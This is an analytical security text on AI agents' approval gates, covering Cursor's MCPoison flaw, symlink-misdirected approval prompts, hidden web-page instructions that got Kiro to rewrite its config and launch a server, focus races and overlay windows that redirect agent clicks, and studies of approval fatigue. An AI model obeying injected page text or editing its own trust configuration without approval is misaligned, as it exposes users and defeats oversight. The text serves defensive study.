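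In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, the approval is also meant to record the task. Claude proposes a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach, and the user approves the whole plan. Code can check a web address against a list of sites, but deciding whether a click fits a written approach takes judgment, and Anthropic describes staying within the plan as something Claude does. The key therefore probably contains the sites, while following the approach depends on the model's behavior. Even on sites the user has marked as always allowed, Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorization. Because of these exceptions, a very broad approval still depends partly on the action.

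### An approved name with a new command

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can start helper programs, called Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, that a project lists in a configuration file. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the program, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor attached this approval to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the file could replace the command in an approved entry, and Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the developer opened the project.

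Researchers at the security company Check Point call the flaw MCPoison. The gate compared only names, when it should also have compared commands and arguments. Of the five fields, the object looked the same but the content had changed. This is also a confused-deputy failure, because the requester was whoever edited the entry, and Cursor ran that person's command with the developer's authority.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed either permission to change the shared project or the ability to write files on the developer's machine, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), its record in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A colleague with permission to change the project could also hide harmful code in the project itself. That makes the flaw less alarming than "remote code execution" suggests, but the check was still inadequate. Hidden project code does nothing until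 the developer runs it, whereas Cursor ran the changed command when the project opened, relying on the developer's approval of a different command.

Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July 2025, thirteen days after the report. It didn't mention the flaw in the release notes, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, brought up a new prompt. Requiring an exact match is crude, since an extra space is usually harmless, but the developer can approve an unnecessary prompt with one click. However, the check covers only the text of the entry. If the command starts a program stored elsewhere, someone could alter that program without changing the text.

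### One client's consent used by another

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a failure in which an approval leaves out who requested access. An MCP server can act as a proxy between AI applications, called clients, and an outside service such as an online file store. The proxy identifies itself to that service with the same fixed ID for every client. When the user first consents, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser so it won't have to ask again.

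If a malicious client later connects through the same proxy, the service finds the cookie and the same ID and does not ask the user for approval again. The client can then obtain an authorization code, a temporary credential that can be exchanged for access to the user's data. *Security Best Practices* classifies this as a confused-deputy problem and attributes it to the combination of the fixed ID, the cookie and dynamic client registration, a feature that lets new clients register themselves. The protocol deprecated that feature as of its 28 July 2026 version, but the attack still applies to some proxies, according to the guidance.

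The service checked the user's browser and the proxy's ID. It should have checked the client too, but couldn't, because the proxy presented every client under the same ID. The problem therefore has to be fixed at the proxy, which can identify the client making each request. *Literature*, a set of notes on the protocol by spinchange, describes the requirement as a separate control for each client. In practice, this means the proxy asks the user about each new client before contacting the service.

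A click doesn't identify who requested it, so desktop applications have the same problem as the file store. Only the agent's own software could distinguish between requesters, and it would have to do so before turning the request into a click.

### Prompts that named the wrong file

An approval can also record the wrong object. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found this flaw in AI coding tools from several vendors and named it GhostApproval. It involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. When a program writes to a link, it changes the file the link points to, which can be outside the project.

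Cursor and Google's Antigravity both showed the user the link's location and then wrote to its target. The approval prompt should have shown the file that would change. Cursor and Google have fixed the problem. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the link, but the prompt described only an edit to a project settings file.

Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. But the user had approved an edit to the file named in the prompt, and the write went to another one. Trusting a project folder isn't the same as agreeing to changes outside it, and the prompt was the user's only chance to notice that the write would land outside the folder. Current versions of Claude Code resolve the link to its target.

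Wiz also found that another tool, Windsurf, saved its changes before showing the buttons to accept or reject them. The user could undo a change through the prompt, but no field in the approval record could have prevented it.

### A file write that nobody had to approve

Kiro, an Amazon Web Services code editor with an AI agent, had a fault that a narrower approval would not have fixed. Like Cursor, Kiro starts the MCP servers listed in a configuration file. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, reports research by the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security in which hidden text on a web page got Kiro to add a server to that file.

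Of the three actions Kiro took after the user's request, only fetching the page depended on the user's consent, which the user gave. Kiro then wrote to its configuration file without asking. It reloaded the file and started the new server, which ran the researchers' code with the user's rights. A pop-up sometimes notified the user of the configuration change and requested approval, but Kiro reloaded the file whatever the user answered.

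MCPoison involved an approval key that matched too much. In Kiro, the write had no key because the gate did not require approval for this file. Limiting the first approval to a single page for a single minute would therefore have changed nothing. Kiro lacked complete mediation, which here means a check on the write and another on the start of the new program.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the general pattern. They write that to find out whether a person could gain access to a file, one has to check the file's current permissions, whether that person can change them, whether the person can change who may change them, and so on. Kiro's configuration file determined which programs Kiro would start, and the agent could edit that file, so any limit on those programs was only as strong as the check on writes to the file.

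Fishbein suggests that a routine request to summarize some documentation would be enough for the attack to work, but in the published test the user told Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. That resembles "take care of it" in LayerX's calendar test, since the user let the page's author make some of the decisions. Unlike in the calendar test, though, the instructions were invisible to anyone who looked at the page. A user can agree to follow a setup guide without reading every line, but that agreement hardly seems to cover lines the author has hidden.

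The model sometimes ignored the hidden text, but the researchers' attack succeeded within one or two attempts. They reported the flaw in February 2026. AWS told them in April that it had deployed a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 contained it.

AWS had tried to fix this fault before. According to The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the same kind of write on the day Kiro came out in July 2025. AWS responded by adding an approval prompt for writes to the file, but only in Kiro's Supervised mode. In Autopilot, the default mode, the agent could still write to the file on its own. The check was therefore missing where users relied on it most, because they don't review each change in Autopilot.

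AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) covers a related flaw that is easily confused with the one Fishbein reported, for which AWS issued no CVE number. It credits another security company, Cymulate, and describes writes to files whose commands could run automatically when the user opened a folder. AWS attributes that flaw to insufficient restrictions on Kiro's file-writing tool and fixed it in version 0.11. The two flaws had much the same cause, and a fix that protects one file at a time leaves other files exposed, as with BILL in Hardy's story.

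### Permissions from first use

Reused approvals were an issue on smartphones before they were one for desktop agents. Android apps typically ask for the camera or microphone when they first need it, and the system stores the answer for that app. A user who allows the microphone for a voice message has, in effect, also allowed the app to use it on another screen, when the user expects no recording.

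*AWare* (Petracca et al., 2017) modifies Android so that each permission covers only a specific combination of app, operation, sensor, the button the user pressed, and the screen on which that button appeared. If the same combination comes up again, the system reuses the user's earlier answer. If the app requests a different operation from the same button, or moves the button to a different screen, the system prompts the user again.

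In a laboratory study, users faced four types of attack in which an app tries to obtain a recording or picture that the user doesn't expect. At most 7 percent of the people using AWare fell for an attack, compared with an average of 85 percent under earlier approaches. In a field study, users had to make an average of 2.28 more decisions per app with AWare. In a compatibility test, 1,000 of the most downloaded Android apps could work effectively under AWare.

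The gap between 7 and 85 percent is large enough that the choice of key clearly mattered. But the researchers chose the attacks with this weakness in mind, so the figures don't show how often such abuse happens in ordinary use. AWare also had an advantage that a desktop agent lacks, because a person pressed the button and Android could connect that press to the operation that followed. When an agent presses the button, the press is no evidence of what the person wanted.

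### More prompts, less attention

Each fact that narrows the key can also produce more questions, and people who see too many prompts may stop reading them. If they approve an action carelessly, even a precise record of the approval is of little use. Saltzer and Schroeder list ease of use among their principles because people have to apply a protection routinely and correctly for it to work. One response is Auto mode in Anthropic's browser extension, which replaces many of the prompts with an automatic safety check on each action, though the company still recommends closer supervision for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

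The objection is right about some fields and much weaker for others. The number of prompts depends on how often each field changes during ordinary work, which varies greatly among the five. MCP configurations seldom change, so Cursor's exact match should cause very few extra prompts for most developers. The text of an email changes with every message, so a key that included it would require a prompt each time.

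In the example with 60 combinations, suppose the user wants all five tasks done in all four apps, and nobody else makes any requests. If approvals are keyed by app alone, the user gets four prompts, one for each app. Adding the requester to the key still produces four prompts, since the requester is always the user, but each approval then admits five combinations instead of 15. Adding the task raises the number of prompts to 20. Including the requester therefore adds no prompts until somebody else tries to use the agent, when a prompt is useful.

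Because OpenWork limits how long each approved session lasts, a person who used it continuously for eight hours would have to approve at least 32 sessions, even if the app, the window and the level of control never changed. The limit makes sense if the user may have walked away or forgotten the approval. For someone who is watching the work, it mostly repeats a question that has the same answer each time, which teaches people to click without reading.

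AWare's field study suggests that a narrower key can add little burden for users, who made only 2.28 extra decisions per app. The result may not carry over to a desktop agent. A phone app has a limited number of buttons that use the microphone, so the user's answers soon cover most of what they do. A desktop agent can take a new route through an application each time, so a key based on buttons and screens might keep producing new prompts.

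Before each action, it makes sense for an agent's approval gate to compare the fields that rarely change, and to ask the user about content only if the action is hard to reverse, such as sending a message or a payment. Recording who requested an action would be the most valuable addition to the app approvals that vendors use now. It would also be the hardest, because the gate would have to determine whether a click came from the user's request or from something the agent read while working.

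## Keyboard focus and input that reaches the wrong window

An approval for a text editor protects the user only if the agent's text goes to that editor. A typing action usually doesn't specify a window, so the text goes to whichever window has keyboard focus when it arrives. The approval gate can therefore check one window while another receives the text.

### Two ways to deliver input

An agent's program can send keystrokes as a physical keyboard does, without specifying a target, and the desktop passes each one to whichever window has focus at that moment. Operating systems also let a program choose the target, either by sending an event to a particular process or by using the accessibility interface to fill in a specific field or press a specific button.

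General keystrokes work in almost any application, including one whose accessibility tree is missing or incomplete. But focus alone determines where they go, and the agent doesn't control focus, because the user, other applications and the operating system can all move it. Hardy's compiler wrote to the file its user named, whereas a general keystroke reaches the approved target only if focus hasn't moved since the approval.

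If the user approved the editor and the program addresses its input to the editor's process, a chat window that comes forward in the meantime doesn't receive the text. The text could still end up in another of the editor's documents or in one of its dialogs, because the address covers the whole process. Addressing the input to a single field prevents that.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the same choice for agents that use a browser, where an action can specify either an element of the page or a position on the screen. They write s_c for the state of the page when the agent observes it and s_u for its state when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that an action a refers to in state s. A race causes a failure when

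s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

For a general keystroke, Bind returns the field that has focus, so any change of focus changes the result. For an action addressed to an element, Bind returns the same element in both states. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails and the agent can look again and try something else, which is much better than typing into the wrong place.

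Operating systems had this problem with files long before agents did. A program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, and someone makes the name refer to a different file between the two steps. Jiang and colleagues explain that the usual fix is to get a stable reference to the file early and use it from then on. Keyboard focus can also change between a check and the action that follows, and it changes far more often than the file a name refers to.

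### An approved editor loses focus

Suppose a user has approved a text editor and wants the agent to add a paragraph to a document.

1. The agent's program takes a screenshot, which shows the editor in front.
2. The model returns a request to type the paragraph.
3. The gate looks up which app is in front, finds the editor, and matches it to the user's approval.
4. A chat app opens a window for an incoming call, and the window takes focus.
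5. The program generates the keystrokes, and the desktop delivers the paragraph to the chat app.

The gate compared the approved app with the app in front at step 3, but it should have compared the approved app with the window that received the text at step 5. Adding the requester, the document and the exact text to the key wouldn't have helped. All of them would have matched, because the desktop determined the recipient after the comparison.

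The damage depends on where the text goes. A paragraph typed into a message box may do no harm until someone sends it, but if the text includes a press of Return, the chat app may send it immediately. In a dialog, the same key may press the default button. If the window took focus by chance, this is only an accident. It becomes a confused-deputy failure if another party timed the window to capture text they had no right to read.

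Typing a long text also extends the period of risk. If the program types 300 characters at 50 characters per second, the last one arrives six seconds after the first, so a single check before the first character doesn't cover the rest.

### The chance of a change inside the gap

The *check-to-use gap* is the time between checking a condition and acting on it, in which the condition can change. Its length matters more than it may seem, because an agent repeats the gamble with every action. Let λ be the rate of focus changes, n the number of actions and g the length of each gap. If changes occur at random, the chance that none falls in a particular gap is e^(−λg). For n separate gaps, the chances multiply to e^(−λng), so

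P(at least one change inside a gap) = 1 − e^(−λng).

Suppose focus changes 20 times an hour and an agent performs 200 actions. If 3 seconds pass between checking focus and sending each input, focus could change unnoticed during a total of 600 seconds. The expected number of changes in that time is 20 × 600 / 3,600, or about 3.3, and the chance of at least one is about 96 percent. With a 10-millisecond gap, the total is only 2 seconds, and the chance falls to about 1 percent. For a single action with a 3-second gap, the chance is 1.7 percent, so a developer who tries an action a few times will probably never see the problem.

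The formula assumes that focus changes occur at a steady rate, independently of one another and of what the agent does. Real changes tend to cluster, because a dialog that takes focus often gives it back. If the 20 changes came as ten close pairs, the two results would be roughly 81 percent and 0.6 percent. The agent's own clicks also open dialogs, some of them late enough to fall in the next gap, which raises the risk. An attacker who can detect when the agent takes a screenshot could change focus in every 3-second gap. Some of the changes counted in the calculation won't misdirect any text, because they will fall in gaps before actions that involve no typing.

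Regular background jobs can move focus too. A user's post on Apple's developer forum, *SecurityAgent stealing keyboard focus on macOS 26 Tahoe*, traces lost focus to device-management software that checks a time setting every 15 minutes. According to the user's logs, each check wakes a macOS process that comes to the front, takes keyboard focus from the active window, and closes within 3 to 15 seconds. The user reported interruptions at 10:13, 10:58, 11:13 and 11:43, all multiples of 15 minutes apart. Developers describe similar behavior in another thread, *SecurityAgent taking focus for plugin in macOS 26.1*, and one also sees it on the previous version of macOS.

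Changes at fixed intervals are not random, but the formula gives a rough idea of the risk if the agent's actions don't follow the same schedule. At four changes an hour, the chance that at least one falls within any of 200 gaps is about 49 percent if each gap lasts 3 seconds, and about 0.2 percent if each lasts 10 milliseconds.

A gate can check which app is in front just before it passes input on, because the check takes little time. But the model chose that input using a screenshot taken before it started reasoning. If focus has since moved to another document in the same editor, checking the app's name would not detect the change.

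### Races in browser, phone and desktop agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that change on a fixed schedule and on five real websites. They assume an attacker who controls only a page the agent visits. In five of the 14 cases, something moved or covered the agent's target element. In seven, information changed, such as a price that rose from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600. In the other two, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA expired.

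Seven agents that click at screen positions failed all 14 cases. The three agents that act on page elements avoided the error in all five cases with moved or covered targets but failed the other nine. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the structure of the page but still clicks at positions, and it did no better than agents that use only screenshots. This suggests that how an agent acts on the page matters more here than how it reads it. Acting on the element can't help with the price, because the "Buy" button is still the right button.

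The researchers then added a monitor to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI. The monitor records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if any of them could matter. It prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. A warning in the model's instructions made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because the model cannot respond to changes after its last screenshot.

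The monitor reduced the gap from around ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. At the invented rates above, 200 gaps of that length would still give about a 13 percent chance of a random change, although an attacker would find them hard to hit on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor can also cause unnecessary pauses, because many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. The success rate does not account for these pauses.

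A program on the same computer can place a window over other applications, which a web page can't do. Xu (2026) studied this stronger attacker in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. On ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, Claude Opus 4.6 acted an average of 6.51 seconds after taking a screenshot (range 3.18 to 13.23). Phone agents appear to have a similar delay. Xu cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for Android agents from *Zero-Permission Manipulation* (2026) by Qian and colleagues, who redirected agents' actions in the same general way.

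In the desktop trials, the screen changed one second after the screenshot. The table shows the share of trials in which this change redirected the agent's click. Each figure is based on 45 trials.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A small window covers the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
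| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu placed the small window where Claude was going to click, and the other two models aimed lower and often missed it, so the second row doesn't mean that Qwen is safer. An attacker who adjusted the position for each model would probably succeed with all of them. More accurate clicking therefore gives no protection against a change in timing, and in this test it made the agent easier to redirect.

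The trials show more clearly that input can be redirected than that redirecting it causes harm. In the second row, the click landed in the attacker's own window, and a program gains little from a click on itself. A program running in the user's session can usually read the user's files without an agent's help. The attacker's program would gain more if the agent typed something confidential into its window. On a Mac, it could also gain from redirecting a click to another application, because the agent has an Accessibility permission that the program may lack.

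Xu measured the effect on clicks but not on typed text. Small notifications and dialogs that appeared after the screenshot redirected no clicks, either because they were elsewhere on the screen or because the agent stopped. But a dialog can take keyboard focus without covering anything, so these results may understate the risk for typed text.

The proposed defense takes a second screenshot just before the click. It compares the area around the target and the rest of the screen with the first screenshot, and it checks whether the list of open windows has changed. With Claude, it stopped the action in all 180 trials that involved a new or raised window, and it added less than 0.1 seconds. It missed the invisible layer almost every time because the two screenshots were identical.

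The defense raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but with so few trials the true rate could be almost 10 percent. It cancels an action when more than 0.2 percent of the pixels outside the target area change. On the 1920 by 1080 screen used in the tests, that is roughly a square of 64 by 64 pixels, so a small video could stop the agent. For typing, checking which window has focus would work better than comparing pixels, because focus can move from one field to another with hardly any visible change.

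Races also affect agents that don't use a screen. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that check a file or a response from another service and use it later, after someone may have changed it. They built a benchmark of 66 tasks and combined prompt rewriting, monitoring of the checked data for changes, and tool fusion, which makes the check and the use happen together. Vulnerabilities in executed runs fell from 12 to 8 percent, a modest gain compared with the browser and desktop results. The high rates in the browser and desktop studies don't show how often races happen in ordinary use, because the desktop trials and nine of the browser cases used staged changes, and the browser researchers chose real websites that change on their own.

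*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counts only two papers on these races, the browser study and the one by Lilienthal and Hong.

### A guardrail that examines the click

*Visual Confused Deputy*, by Liu and colleagues, lists races as one of three causes of misdirected clicks. It also proposes a guardrail that runs outside the agent and checks each click in two ways. An image classifier compares the area under the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. A text classifier compares the model's stated reasoning with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. The guardrail blocks the click if either classifier finds a problem.

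The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three misses, for a total of 1,040 cases. The best version of the guardrail caught 87.4 percent of the misses (recall) and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct clicks (specificity). In that version, the text classifier can block a click that the image classifier allowed, but it can't reverse the image classifier's decision to block one.

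These figures look less useful when wrong clicks are rare. In the test, three in four clicks were wrong. If only 4 of an agent's 200 clicks were wrong, the guardrail would stop three or four of them, along with about 22 correct ones. Nearly nine out of ten warnings would be false, and the user would soon learn to dismiss them.

In a smaller test, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful scenarios taken from a safety benchmark, but Liu and colleagues count only one as a real mismatch between what the model meant to click and what it would have clicked. They call the other six blocks coincidental, because the buttons looked dangerous whatever the reason for the click. The guardrail also blocked two of six safe scenarios, including an ordinary use of "Send".

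The researchers acknowledge that the guardrail cannot judge typed text, such as the body of an email or a command in a terminal. It examines each click separately, so it misses steps that are harmful only in combination. It also makes errors on small toolbar icons. Someone has to prepare the stored examples for each workplace, and an attacker might find inputs that fool the classifiers.

The guardrail doesn't solve the race problem either. Liu and colleagues claim that it covers misjudged positions and partly covers altered screenshots, but they don't claim it covers changes between the screenshot and the click. Xu likewise notes that the guardrail tests whether the click fits the screenshot, and the screen may have changed since. Because the guardrail also doesn't check typed text, keyboard focus is entirely outside its scope.

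The paper also overstates how often agents miss. It reports that 56.7 percent of desktop agents' actions hit the wrong target, and argues from this that an attack would look like a routine mistake. Its source, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), measured whether agents finish tasks and reported no misclick rate. The figure is probably the share of tasks that Claude 4 Sonnet did not complete in that study, since it completed 43.3 percent when it could take up to 50 steps and use extra tools.

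The failure rate doesn't measure how often an agent misclicks, because an agent can fail for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the request or running out of steps, and it can also notice a misclick and recover. The rate also comes from a 2025 model. In Xu's small-window trials, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 clicked within a small area around the button all 45 times. The target was easy and the page was simple, so this result doesn't establish how often current models miss in crowded professional software, but it does make a general misclick rate above 50 percent hard to believe.

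### Hidden apps, session locks and background windows

Vendors reduce the number of windows that can interfere. According to Anthropic, Claude Code hides the other visible apps when it starts to control the screen and restores them at the end of the turn. The terminal stays visible so the user can follow the work, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots. Hiding the other apps makes a stray click less likely to bring an unapproved app forward.

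Hiding an app doesn't necessarily stop it from coming back to the front, and it doesn't remove system dialogs or those of the approved app. In the editor example, hiding the chat app would help only if it could not open a call window while hidden. Anthropic's guide does not describe a check of keyboard focus immediately before Claude Code types.

Claude Code also treats terminals and code editors as click-only. This helps keep stray text out of terminals, the worst place for it to land because they may run it as a command. The restriction protects against a focus change only if the gate identifies the receiving app when it delivers the text. If it checks earlier, a terminal that takes focus afterward could still receive the keystrokes.

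A second measure prevents two Claude sessions from sharing the keyboard. A session takes a lock with its first screen action and keeps it until the session exits, even if the task ends earlier. Any other session that tries to use the screen gets an error. The lock coordinates only Claude's own sessions, so the user, ordinary applications and other companies' agents can still move focus.

Running the agent in the background could remove much of the problem. *Claude Code can now use your Mac in the background*, from KNTS, reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude can click, type and open approved apps on a Mac while the user works in another app. The user's keystrokes go to the app that has focus, so Claude's text presumably reaches its app by a separate route. If that route sends text directly to the approved app, another app that comes to the front will not receive it, but a dialog inside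 the approved app still could.

Both companies also have their agents avoid screen control where possible. OpenAI recommends using a dedicated plugin or MCP server instead when the target app has one. Claude tries such connections first, then terminal commands and its browser extension, and screen control last. A request sent through a plugin specifies its recipient, so it doesn't depend on which window has focus.

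### A focus guard that stopped working

Background control can also send the user's text to the agent's window. In *I had a focus guard. macOS Tahoe walked through it three times*, the developer כהן describes this happening with Safari MCP, a tool that lets an agent operate the user's signed-in Safari browser while the user works elsewhere. The browser would jump to the front while the user was typing, and a few characters of a Slack message would end up in Safari's address bar.

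As a guard, the tool already recorded which app was in front before it used Safari and restored that app afterward. This relied on Safari coming forward only when the tool told it to. On macOS Tahoe, Safari also came forward when a script changed a window's address, size or current tab.

Three faults in the guard then became noticeable. The guard covered the tool's slow way of running scripts but not the fast one, which handled most requests. It also didn't wait for macOS to finish restoring the user's app, so keystrokes could still go to Safari for 5 to 50 milliseconds. And macOS sometimes ignored the request to restore the app and reported no error.

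The old guard asked macOS to switch apps but didn't check that focus had moved. כהן added that check and extended the guard to the fast route. The guard now requests the switch, waits 5 milliseconds and checks which app is in front. If Safari is still in front, the guard hides it, and macOS brings forward the next app, normally the one the user was working in. The account doesn't measure how often focus still stays in the wrong app, so the evidence for the repair is the developer's own experience.

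The wider coverage caused a new fault. Every three seconds, the tool read the name of a Safari window to check whether the user had changed profiles, and this check now triggered the guard too. If the user had switched to Safari on purpose, the guard treated the switch as stolen focus and hid Safari, because it checked only which app was in front, not who had put it there. The developer exempted the name check, which cannot bring Safari forward. The guard could presumably still hide Safari if the user switches to it during a call that the guard covers.

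## When the act of approving goes to the wrong prompt

A change in keyboard focus can send an agent's text to the wrong window. It can also send the user's own keypress to an approval prompt that the user hasn't noticed, and the gate then records an approval.

A recorded approval amounts to consent only if the person saw the request, the text of the prompt matched what the software would run, and the person meant the keypress or click for that prompt. If any of these conditions fails, a narrow approval key or a short lifetime can limit the damage, but the gate still relies on a decision the user never made.

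### An Enter key meant for something else

In August 2025, Cursor users complained that its approval prompts took focus while they were typing. In the forum thread *Composer hijacks focus*, a user of version 1.5.3 reported that while they were writing in a chat or a file, focus jumped to a command the agent proposed and the rest of the window dimmed. Another user said the same thing happened twice while they were working in a terminal, "timed when I hit enter".

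In *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, the user was about to send a message when the agent asked to check out files, which can replace current files with stored versions. The Enter keypress went to the agent's prompt, and the user had to recreate a file.

Judging by these accounts, Cursor accepted any Enter keypress that arrived while the prompt had focus, when it should have accepted only one the user meant for the prompt. Cursor's staff replied in the first thread that version 1.6 would contain a fix.

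These user reports don't show how often the problem occurred, but it can happen without unusual bad luck. Suppose someone presses Enter every 20 seconds on average and needs 0.3 seconds to notice a new prompt and stop. The chance that an Enter meant for something else lands in a given prompt is 0.3 / 20, or 1.5 percent. Over 50 prompts, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53 percent.

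If the agent proposed a command in response to something it read, a stray keypress that approves the command causes a confused-deputy failure, because the agent then carries out a stranger's request with the user's authority.

In a later report of a related fault, *CMD+ENTER confirms / approves instead of sends new message*, Eugen_Konkov found that in a pre-release of version 3.1.0, one press of the shortcut both approved a pending request and queued the user's message. The same keys triggered both actions, so this could happen without focus moving. Staff called it a known bug and suggested clicking the buttons instead.

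In 2026, Cursor was still moving focus between agents. According to *An agent finishing shouldn't silently change active window*, Cursor can switch to an agent that has just finished while the user is typing instructions to another. One user reproduced this in version 3.13.25, built on 28 July 2026. Gabe made the same complaint in *Please Stop Changing Focus on Agent Complete*. Staff said they had fixed several related cases but couldn't give a date for fixing this one. The danger users describe is sending a half-written instruction to the wrong agent, so the threads don't show that the 2025 approval bug came back. They do show that fixing one prompt left other focus changes in place.

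### A prompt that displayed a different command

Because of a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its owner's machines, a user could read a prompt carefully, approve it deliberately and still authorize something else. GitHub Advisory Database's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026, GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp) explains the cause.

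Some commands consist of an outer program that starts an inner command. OpenClaw recognized the outer program by its file name alone. It then displayed only the inner command for approval but ran the whole command. A user could therefore approve what looked like a harmless version check and unknowingly run an attacker's program with a familiar name.

The attacker needed to place or select the outer program on the machine and get the agent to propose a command of the right form. The advisory rates the flaw as high in severity but the attack as complex. The prompt should have shown the complete command. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the exact program and arguments it will run, and it shows the inner command only as a secondary preview. The GhostApproval prompts were inaccurate in the same way, because they named a link but not the file it pointed to.

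Users may not know what a command will do even when the prompt shows it exactly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on files. If the command runs a setup script, for example, the user sees the script's name but authorizes whatever code is inside. OpenClaw's repair wouldn't help here, because the prompt already matches the command.

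It also matters who writes the description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares descriptions written by the agent with a card that separate, trusted code generates from the action. In one example, the user asks the agent to email a report to a manager. A compromised agent adds an outsider as a hidden recipient and leaves this out of its description. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

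Across all attacks in this test, the card raised the share the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part in the study, so it shows that the card contains the information an approver needs, but not that a busy person would read it.

### How carefully people read

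Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless. Their rejection of 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval is more telling. They evidently read some requests and object to them, but they seldom object to individual commands.

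Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor. Partway through a coding task, one permission prompt showed the testers a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have read less carefully than they would at home. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them read more carefully. Neither factor obviously explains the decline over a session, but we would expect such a decline if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless.

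Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. In the experiment, the check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands and missed only six that people had refused. But the announcement gives no figure for how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The results are better evidence that people miss dangerous commands than that this check can stop them without blocking too many harmless ones.

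Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. This makes inattention more harmful, because a click meant to dismiss one prompt also authorizes later actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A product that asks less often after a long run of approvals could therefore be relying on clicks that aren't evidence of trust.

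Some users who skip approval prompts may still watch the agent for trouble. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Clicks drawn to a hidden or moved button

Misdirected consent was a problem in web browsers well before AI agents. In *clickjacking*, one website tricks a user into clicking a control that belongs to another, for example by making the control transparent and laying it over a harmless-looking button. The click is real and comes from the signed-in user, so the receiving site has no obvious reason to reject it.

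*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) sets out three conditions that a browser should enforce before it delivers a click to a sensitive control. The user must be able to see the whole control (display), the cursor must show where the click will land (pointer), and the control must have been there long enough for the user to understand it (timing). The paper compares a timing violation to a check-to-use race that happens to a person instead of a program.

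The pointer condition has a keyboard version. In an attack called strokejacking, a page invites the user to type in one field and briefly moves focus to a hidden field on another site. Cursor's prompts had much the same effect on people's typing, although nobody designed them to deceive.

Huang and colleagues tested attacks on pointer and timing with 2,064 online participants, randomly assigned to groups. The table shows how many in each group clicked the target.

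| Attack | No defense | With a defense |
|---|---|---|
| A false cursor leads the real one to a webcam "Allow" button | 31 of 72 | 3 of 72 when the screen around the button freezes |
| A permission window opens between the two clicks of a double-click | 43 of 90 | 1 of 89 with a half-second delay; 0 of 88 when the pointer must leave the window and re-enter |
| A "Like" button replaces a target in a fast clicking game | 83 of 84 | 45 of 73 with several defenses combined |

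In a comparison group for the webcam test, 4 of 68 people clicked "Allow" without being tricked, so freezing the screen reduced the attack's success rate to about what ordinary curiosity or error would produce. The permission window in the double-click test imitated Google's screen for granting account access, which makes it the closest of the three to an agent's approval prompt. The researchers preferred pointer re-entry to a delay because it doesn't slow down a user who is ready, and because an attacker can defeat a delay by persuading people to wait before they click.

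The deception made no measurable difference to the game's 98 percent success rate. In another group, the "Like" button appeared in plain view as the next target, and again 83 of 84 people clicked it, because the game had already taught them to click whatever came next.

The defenses in the last row had mixed results for a similar reason. Of 73 people, 45 eventually clicked the button, but only 3 did so the first time their pointer reached it. The others had moved the pointer away and come back, so many had probably noticed the button and decided to click it anyway. A delay or a pointer rule can stop a click that the user meant for something else, but it does little to stop a user who sees the button and doesn't care what it does.

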